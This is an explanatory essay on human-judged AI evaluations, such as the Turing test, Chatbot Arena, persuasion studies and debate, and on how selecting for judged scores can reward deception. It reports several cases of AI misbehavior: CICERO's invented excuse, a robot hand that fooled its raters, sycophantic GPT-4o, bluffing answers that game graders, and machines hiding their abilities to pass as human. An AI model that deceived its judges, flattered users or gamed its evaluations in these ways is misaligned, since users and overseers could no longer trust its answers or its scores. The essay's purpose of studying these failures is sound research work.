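# Evaluations That Reward Fooling a Human Judge and What They Select For

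## How human-judged evaluations work and what counts as deception

Some AI evaluations score a system by whether it convinces a human judge that it is human, that its answer is good, that its claim is true, or that it won an argument. The oldest is the imitation game, better known as the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the version that UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes, an interrogator uses a split screen to exchange text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a chatbot. After five minutes, the interrogator has to say which witness is the person. If the interrogator picks the chatbot, the chatbot wins the round because the interrogator believes something false about it.

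A judged score is based on a judge's verdict, rating or change of belief rather than on a check against the facts. A system can usually raise its judged score either by doing better work or by making the judge think that it has. Three questions are easy to confuse, though a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the rules of the evaluation require the judge to form a false belief. The second is whether, if they don't, optimizing the score produces one anyway. The third is whether the system knows that what it says is false.

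### Why researchers use human judges

The usual way to test a language model is to give it a fixed set of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Chatbot Arena* before explaining why they built something else. Fixed questions are rarely open-ended, so they miss much of what people do with a chatbot, and they can leak into training data over time. For many complex tasks, such as writing a wedding toast, a definitive correct answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

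Human judgment can also help train systems toward goals that people can recognize but cannot specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A designer would have to write the goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward behavior the designer doesn't want. But a person can watch two attempts and say which was better, and in some domains people find that easier than scoring each one.

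Other studies measure the judge's reaction itself, so no answer key could replace it. For example, whether a chatbot can change a voter's mind depends partly on the voter. Turing's choice of judge partly reflects the same interest. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators because he expected experts to explain away any sign of intelligence in a machine, and because a pass would then mark a change in how the public saw machines.

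### Five protocols in outline

In an imitation game, an interrogator questions two witnesses, a human and a machine, and sees only their typed replies. The machine's score is the share of rounds in which the interrogator takes it for the human. Some researchers run a simpler form in which the interrogator questions a single witness and classifies it as human or machine.

In a human-likeness evaluation, a judge reads a system's messages or talks with it, then rates on a scale how natural or how human it seems. The judge doesn't have to guess whether the system is a machine, and often already knows that it is. The score is the average rating.

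In a preference vote, a person judges which of two answers is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models side by side, and presses one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and uses the votes to rank the models.

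In a persuasion study, the judge is the person the system tries to persuade. Participants state how strongly they believe a claim, talk with a model that argues for it, and then state their belief again. The score is the belief shift, which is the belief after the conversation minus the belief before it.

In a debate, two AI debaters argue for different answers to the same question before a judge who could not easily answer it alone, perhaps because the judge lacks the training or cannot see the text in dispute. The judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. A debater's score is how often it wins. An experimenter who knows the correct answer independently of the judge (the ground truth) can also count how often the judge picks correctly. That is a score for the debate protocol, not for either debater.

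### How a score comes to shape a system

None of these scores changes a system by itself. That takes selection: somebody keeps what scores well and drops the rest.

The lightest form of selection is choosing among prompts or finished systems. In imitation games, researchers often give the model a persona prompt, a set of instructions to play a human character with a particular tone and habits. Someone who writes ten persona prompts and keeps the one that fools the most interrogators has selected for fooling interrogators, even though the underlying model is unchanged. A company that buys whichever model tops a leaderboard selects among whole systems in the same way.

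Training alters the model itself. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form goes back to work by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict those choices. The system was then trained to get the highest predicted reward, while people continued to compare new clips of its behavior. The reward model saved labor, since people had to judge less than one percent of what the system did. For chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips, and the rest of the process is much the same.

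The mathematics is short. If the reward model assigns total rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

and training moves the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and Chiang and colleagues use the same model to turn Arena votes into a ranking. Nothing in it depends on whether the person was right. A preference that rests on a mistake raises $r_1$ exactly as much as a well-founded one. Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error, by assuming a ten percent chance that the rater answers at random. That takes care of slips. It does nothing about a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, and that is the kind a system can learn to exploit.

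User approval can also determine which version of a model a company releases, whatever part it plays in training. OpenAI has described such a decision about a 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the users who tried it responded well, the A/B tests (which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results) looked good, and the company had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, later withdrew it, and concluded that launching it had been a mistake.

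### Deception, concealment, fabrication and honest error

Whether these evaluations select for deception depends on how the word is defined, and researchers disagree. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. On this definition, a system can deceive without literally having beliefs or goals. The paperLeaves that question aside because it is hard to say whether AI systems have beliefs, and the harm to the people misled does not depend on the answer. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the false belief should change what the receiver does in the signaler's favor, which in a judged evaluation means changing how the judge votes.

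Philosophers have mostly used a stricter definition than this. In the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and they use "mislead" for cases that may be unintentional.

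An intermediate definition works better for reading an evaluation. Here, a system deceives when it causes a false belief that serves its objective by saying something it represents as false or misleading. For example, a chatbot deceives if it tells an interrogator that it is a psychology student who overslept, when it represents itself as a language model and the story helps it win. This definition is narrower than the one from Park and colleagues, which could include a pattern of wrong answers that raters happen to like. It also doesn't require showing that a machine has human-like intentions.

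The other terms cover cases that people often lump in with deception:

- Concealment is hiding a fact, an ability or an action that would change the judge's verdict, with or without a false statement. A debater conceals if it quotes a passage accurately and leaves out the next sentence, which it recognizes as fatal to its case.
- Fabrication is a factual claim with no support in the evidence available to the system, whether or not the system recognizes this. An invented journal citation is the familiar example.
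- Honest error is a false statement that matches what the system represents as true, such as a wrong date for a treaty that the model learned from a faulty source.

Fabrication and deception can overlap. A fabricated citation is also deception if the model represents the article as nonexistent and cites it anyway to win a rater's approval, but often the model may have no settled representation either way. In a parallel case from philosophy, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception. Under the narrower definition used here, it is fabrication, and calling it deception would require evidence that Michael had some belief about the bridge's condition.

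A false statement alone does not show deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, illustrate this with a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. The statement is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better training signals and calibration may fix the first two, while the third calls for constraints on the system's objectives.

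Real transcripts are no easier to interpret. Park and colleagues describe CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. It went offline for ten minutes, then told a human player who asked where it had been that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They call this a bald-faced lie. The statement was false, and it may have helped CICERO pass as a trustworthy human. But CICERO learned to chat from human players' messages, so it could also have produced the sentence because human players write such things. We can't tell from the transcript alone which explanation is right.

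Evidence about what the model represents as true would help decide whether a statement is deceptive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gathers this evidence by asking the model about the same fact under different conditions. One prompt pressures the model to say something false. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Write $S$ for the statement under pressure, $B$ for the belief and $T$ for the truth. A lie is then $S \neq B$, and an inaccuracy is $B \neq T$. These are measured separately because a model can lie about a fact it knows or honestly state a false belief. For judged evaluations, the method is limited because it covers only explicit falsehoods, and so misses concealment, and because the researchers build the intent to mislead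 into the scenarios without testing for it separately.

A scoring rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also uses a cautious standard for deception. It excludes ordinary mistakes in fact or reasoning, and a contradiction alone is not sufficient evidence, because a typo or a mix-up between option labels could explain it.

Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In an example from the philosophical literature, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true and would pass a fact-check, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she went on a date with him the night before.

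### Rules that require a false belief and rules that only permit one

The imitation game is unusual in that its rules give one player the goal of creating a false belief. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes the game with a man, a woman and an interrogator who has to tell which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to answer truthfully. He then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part. The machine can win only if the interrogator ends up mistaken. Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego study in which a language model passed for human more often than the real humans did, calls the test "a game about lying for the models."

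An interrogator who knows that one witness is a machine posing as a person may still believe a chatbot that says "I'm a student", so the claim can be deception. It may not be a lie, according to some philosophers, who hold that a speaker lies only in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. The interrogator's consent to the game affects whether the deception wrongs anyone, but not which behavior scores well.

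In the other protocols, creating a false belief is only one way to score. A model can also win a preference vote with a better answer, shift a belief with good evidence, or win a debate because its side is right. A system can earn a high human-likeness rating from a judge who knows what it is. The exceptions are models assigned a false position. A model arguing for a false claim gains only by making people believe it more, and a debater defending the wrong answer wins only if the judge picks that answer. The same debate study can therefore require one debater to give the judge a false belief and reward its opponent for preventing it.

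Optimization may lead a judge to a false belief even when the rules only permit one. OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, but the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The evaluators believed it was one and rewarded the robot. OpenAI wrote that such systems "trick the evaluators", but there is little reason to suppose that this robot represented the evaluators' beliefs, or represented anything as false. It had found a position that people approved of. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

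### Measuring an ability and rewarding it

An evaluation that requires deception may still be worth running. Ben Bergen, Jones's coauthor, points out that plenty of people would like to use bots to talk others into revealing their social security numbers, and estimating that danger requires measuring how well models pass for human. This kind of evaluation measures a capability, but it provides much less evidence about propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to pose as a person. A score rewards deception only when somebody selects on it, so researchers who record the result and change nothing have not rewarded deception.

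This distinction explains much of the disagreement over Turing's test. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, objects that the test makes fooling an interrogator the mark of intelligence, and asks why the two should be related. Gonçalves replies to this line of criticism that Turing never meant to encourage trickery, because a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". Pantsar would also prefer that developers not build systems with the test in mind. Gonçalves seems right about selection, but his condition doesn't change the rules of the game, since a machine that wasn't built for the test still has to mislead the interrogator to win. A persona prompt written to help a model pass the test seems to violate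 the condition mildly.

The people who run an evaluation may have little control over whether developers use it only to measure models or also to choose which ones to release. Chiang and colleagues set up Chatbot Arena to compare models, and leading developers soon began citing its public leaderboard. Any of those developers can try several versions of a model and release the one that visitors to the site prefer.

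## Working out in advance what a score rewards

An evaluation's designer can work out what selecting on the score would favor before anyone runs it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did this for benchmarks with an answer key in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Real scores fit this prediction. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

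With a human judge, the same exercise also needs an estimate of how the judge responds to each kind of answer. It has four steps:

1. List the behaviors that could raise the score, honest and dishonest.
2. Estimate how often the judge accepts each one.
3. Find the best honest score, which is the highest score that a participant who never misleads the judge could reach under the rules.
4. Compare it with the best score that any behavior could reach.

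A large gap means that a system can gain by misleading the judge, whether or not any current system does so.

### Listing behaviors and estimating the judge's response

The list of ways to try to raise a score should include good work, since trying to raise a score isn't necessarily gaming it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who can put effort into several activities, some of which improve them and some of which only improve how they look to the evaluator. The evaluator must find a rule that rewards the first kind more. When people vote on answers to factual questions, the list might include solving the problem, admitting doubt, stating a guess with confidence, leaving out contrary evidence, agreeing with the user and inventing a citation.

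To estimate how the judge will respond, the experimenter needs a small pilot using answers already known to be right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) has a usable design. High school graduates judged AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they could follow but usually couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Those who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. The rates were 75% and 58% with an explanation arguing for the answer, and 68% and 47% with arguments on both sides. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

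Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. The evidence is fairly good for right answers but weak for wrong ones, because each condition had 25 people judging four wrong answers each, and a five-point difference could easily be chance. For planning, it matters more that these judges accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in every condition.

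The pilot should also give judges the same feedback they will get in the real evaluation, because feedback can greatly change the estimate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser over several rounds. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two advisers as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants, so it belongs on the list even when the questions are factual.

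### The best honest score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose judges accept 80% of correct answers, 20% of plainly wrong answers, 70% of persuasive wrong answers and 10% of "I don't know" answers.

The best honest score depends on what the participant knows. A participant who knows every answer can score 80% honestly, and no other behavior scores higher. One who knows half the answers and admits ignorance about the rest scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. It would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75% if it bluffed persuasively about the rest. For a participant who knows 5% of the answers, the honest score is 13.5% and the bluffing score is 70.5%. The gap between the best score and the honest score can therefore be zero, 30 points or 57 points under the same judge and rules, so a designer should calculate it at the difficulty the evaluation will have.

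*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar result for people facing an automated decision. When real improvement is hard enough, everyone in the model who acts at all chooses manipulation.

For benchmarks with an answer key, Kalai and colleagues recommend the old remedy of penalizing errors, and add that each question should state the penalty. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a one-point penalty, that threshold is 50%.

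The remedy is weaker with a fallible judge, because the penalty applies only to errors the judge catches. In the example, with a one-point penalty, a participant who knows nothing still gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per persuasive bluff. Bluffing loses points on average once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points. But above 4 points, even correct answers lose points on average, since judges reject a fifth of them. The designer therefore has to choose a penalty between these two values, and no such penalty exists if judges accept persuasive errors as often as correct answers.

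A related measurement is possible once an evaluation is running. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "Mislead gap" as the score a system gets through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without the shortcut. In paired comparisons on benchmarks for AI agents, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These figures are for shortcuts that had already been found, so they don't show how inflated a typical score is. The baseline is the system's actual score without the shortcut, which may be well below the best honest score. A shortcut also needn't deceive anyone. For example, one agent got full marks for submitting a sorting method that was already public, on a task meant to test whether it could find one.

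Some scoring rules can, in theory, remove the reward for misleading. One is peer prediction, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies to language models. A separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the log probability that the expert assigns to the first participant's actual answer, so the expert doesn't have to judge who is right. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. Honesty may still not be the best strategy when other participants are dishonest. The shared prior is also a strong assumption, though Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied group of participants and experts can approximately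 replace it.

### What selection does to two pools

The gap shows what a system could gain, but how quickly selection favors misleading answers also depends on what the system already produces. Suppose two sets of judges review a pool of answers in turn, with the same invented acceptance rates as before, and only accepted answers stay in the pool after each round. Each round multiplies the share of every kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

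The easy pool starts with 50% correct answers, 40% plainly wrong ones and 10% persuasive wrong ones. After one round, these become 0.40, 0.08 and 0.07, which add up to 0.55, so correct answers are now 0.40/0.55 = 73% of the pool. The hard pool starts with 5%, 80% and 15% of the same three types.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy pool:** correct | 50% | 73% | 83% |
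| Plainly wrong | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| Persuasive wrong | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Persuasive share of all errors | 20% | 47% | 75% |
| **Hard pool:** correct | 5% | 13% | 23% |
| Plainly wrong | 80% | 52% | 23% |
| Persuasive wrong | 15% | 34% | 53% |
| Persuasive share of all errors | 16% | 40% | 70% |

In the easy pool, selection makes correct answers more common, as its designer intended, and a check against ground truth would confirm this. But the surviving errors are harder to catch. The judges haven't changed, yet their false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they accept) rises from 30% in the original pool to 58% after two rounds. In the hard pool, correct answers also become more common, but more than half of the remaining answers are persuasive and wrong.

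Measuring only the overall false positive rate would hide this difference. That rate starts at 30% in the easy pool and 28% in the hard one, so a designer might conclude that the judges do slightly better on hard questions. The pilot therefore needs a separate estimate for each behavior.

Something like the hard pool occurs in practice. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to regrade math solutions that had passed an automatic checker. When the model had needed two attempts to pass, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that regraded the five-to-eight-attempt group marked only 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong, so a designer who relied on either model would have missed at least half of the errors.

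The two-round example assumes that the second set of judges makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is often false. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers on a math benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. In the extreme case, where every answer convinces either all judges or none, the second round changes nothing and the easy pool stays at 73% correct. Generating more answers doesn't help either. If a system submits one accepted answer at random, Iyengar's formula limits its chance of being correct to at most the first-round figure, 73% for the easy pool and 13% for the hard one.

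Whether selection is worthwhile then depends on how much harm an accepted error does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a case where an accepted wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. For almost all the models analyzed, the best number of attempts was zero.

### The covariance rule

The two pools are examples of a general rule. Let $\pi(y)$ be the share of output $y$ in the original pool and $r(y)$ its reward. Suppose selection multiplies each share by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ measures how strong the selection is. The new shares are

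$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}.$$

An idealized version of RLHF has this form. It maximizes the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if the output shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is how often the behavior occurs. Differentiating that average with respect to $\beta$ gives

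$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] = \mathbb{E}_\beta[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g, r).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the pool hasn't changed yet. For weak selection, the change in how often the behavior occurs is therefore approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \beta\,p\,(\bar r_g - \bar r),$$

where $p$ is the behavior's share of the original pool, $\bar r_g$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole pool. A behavior spreads if it earns more than the pool's average. It doesn't need to earn more than good work does.

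If the reward is the acceptance rate, the average reward in the easy pool is 0.55. The covariance is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.125 for correct answers and 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.015 for persuasive errors, so correct answers initially gain about eight times as fast. In the hard pool the average is 0.305, and the covariances are 0.025 for correct answers and 0.059 for persuasive errors, so persuasive errors initially gain more than twice as fast. The judges are the same, but the hard pool contains so many plainly wrong answers that the acceptance rate for persuasive errors is well above average.

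For a round in which judges only accept or reject, dividing the covariance by the average acceptance rate makes the rule exact. In the easy pool, 0.015/0.55 is 2.7 points, which raises the share of persuasive errors from 10% to 12.7%. The share then stops growing because the average acceptance rate of the remaining answers has risen to 70%, the same as the rate for persuasive errors.

### When preference data favor agreement

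Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the covariance rule for language models and apply it to sycophancy. They show that under weak optimization, RLHF makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if replies that agree get a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. They trace this reward gap to the raters' choices.

Whether the learned reward favors agreeing with a user's mistake depends on how raters compare replies that agree with the mistake and replies that correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in a pair with probability $P$, the log-odds of that preference are $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds across pairs is positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the average has to exceed a margin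 that depends on the size of the misfit.

A learned reward can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. In an invented example, raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because the mistake there is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction. A designer who only counts wins could wrongly predict that the reward favors agreement.

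Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using questions to which a user had added a mistaken suggestion or an unwarranted challenge. For each question, they generated 64 replies by telling a model to agree with the user and 64 by telling it to correct the user, then scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several replies to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the prompts where agreement had earned the higher average reward and less common on the others.

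The second result supports the rule more strongly than the first supports a preference for agreement itself. The prediction could have failed, but its direction held for replies from a model that hadn't supplied the original measurements. The agreeing and correcting replies, however, came from different instructions and probably differed in tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging style, and they didn't control for length. The reward models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters. And since correction scored higher on most prompts, the 30–40% figure doesn't by itself imply that training makes a model more sycophantic overall.

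They also conjecture that the bias should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, as in Chatbot Arena, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that shares it. They haven't tested this.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

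where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. Among all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF. It stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The practical difficulty is that someone has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. If the detector makes systematic errors, training can exploit those too.

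### Where the rule stops working

The covariance rule predicts only the direction in which selection starts, and stronger selection may reverse it. Suppose every correct answer earns a reward of 1, while 99% of wrong answers earn 0 and 1% earn 5. The average reward of a wrong answer is only 0.05, so weak selection favors correct answers. But because $e^{\beta r}$ grows quickly with $r$, the rare high-scoring wrong answers make selection favor wrong answers overall once $\beta$ passes about 1. This example adapts a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) makes the same point about generating many answers and keeping the top-scoring one. The outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores, which can't be determined from the averages.

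If selection on the hard pool continued with independent judges, persuasive errors would peak at 62% after four rounds and then decline, and correct answers would overtake them in the ninth round. This happens only because the judges accept 80% of correct answers and 70% of persuasive errors. If they accepted 85% of persuasive errors, further selection would eventually leave almost nothing but these errors. So a designer should estimate acceptance rates for the most convincing errors as well as for typical ones.

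The rule also doesn't account for behaviors missing from the pool, because the covariance is zero when $p = 0$, however well the behavior would score. For example, a sample of early attempts by OpenAI's simulated robot hand might not have included the trick it later learned, which was to look as if it was grasping an object. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing, as in later experiments on misled raters, or make fabrication more common, as in some work on persuasion. The designer should therefore list behaviors by thinking about what would fool the judge as well as by reading samples, and should repeat the estimates as training proceeds.

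Finally, the calculation doesn't reveal intent. A persuasive error has the same covariance whether the system believes it, has no settled view, or represents it as false. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, similarly warns that a symptom such as a gamed score doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

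## Imitation games: which behaviour wins

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing also worked out much of what it would reward. He replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman. The witnesses can boast as much as they like about their charm, strength or heroism, because the interrogator can't demand a demonstration.

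In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column would produce this error. Turing doesn't mention it, so it could be a misprint, but it fits his later reply to the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its accuracy. He writes that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator instead of trying to get the sums right.

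A machine that can add perfectly does better in the imitation game by hiding that ability. A long pause conceals its speed, and a wrong answer is deception if the machine represents the right one. Turing accepts that the game is weighted against machines, since slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose a man pretending to be a machine. He calls this objection very strong, but thinks it needn't worry us if someone builds a machine that plays well anyway.

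Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes. Some later organizers turned this into a pass mark, so that a machine passed if it fooled 30% of its judges. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland finds a different standard in the text, by which the machine does well if interrogators are wrong about it as often as they are about the man imitating a woman.

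### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

The early programs that did well at passing for people had characters that excused their weaknesses. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used a script to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby presented PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia. Its suspicion and sudden changes of subject fit the character, though they would have looked like faults in another program. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients could tell them apart only about half the time, no better than guessing.

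The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner set up in the early 1990s, made this approach competitive. Gonçalves notes that the program PC Therapist won the first three contests. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, was a psychology graduate who had become a programmer. The first contest limited each program to one topic, and Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected in 1994 that this was a style, not a topic, and that it let nonsensical replies pass for jokes. He thought a prize for something so far beyond the technology of the day would reward tricks more than research.

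Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford went further in their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. As Gonçalves recounts, they found the test biased toward one species, and circular because its only definition of human conversational ability was whatever passes the test. That same year Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize", but the contest continued into the 2010s.

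In the best-known success of this period, at a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to the boy's age and its odd English to writing in a second language. BBVA OpenMind describes the event as the first time a machine passed the Turing test, which is true only if the pass mark is 30%.

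Programmers worked out what judges would forgive and wrote it into ELIZA, PARRY and Goostman, none of which was trained on judges' verdicts. In terms of the earlier calculation, the programmers had found replies that had a high acceptance rate and required little ability.

### The San Diego experiments

Modern models won most clearly in the split-screen experiment at San Diego, which Jones and Bergen report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In an earlier study with a single witness, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. A high score is easier to get there, since an interrogator can call every witness human. In the split-screen experiment, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a person and can compare them directly.

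The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness, and received no feedback after a round. Messages could be at most 300 characters. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models and a version of ELIZA. Each language model received a short prompt with the rules of the game, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. The researchers also gave some witnesses the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table covers 1,023 games and shows the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

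| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators don't pick out the real person significantly more often than chance. This criterion treats a failure to find a difference as a success, so inattentive interrogators would help any machine pass. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this weakness, which Hayes and Ford had already seen. They included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators in both groups easily beat chance against ELIZA, so most of them were attentive enough to catch a weak machine.

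Small studies also make the criterion easier to meet. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42%, which isn't significantly below half but would have been with twice as many games. This problem doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which won significantly more than half of its games in both groups.

Which systems pass depends heavily on the pass mark. If fooling 30% of interrogators were enough, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed without a persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have come within three percentage points of passing among Prolific workers.

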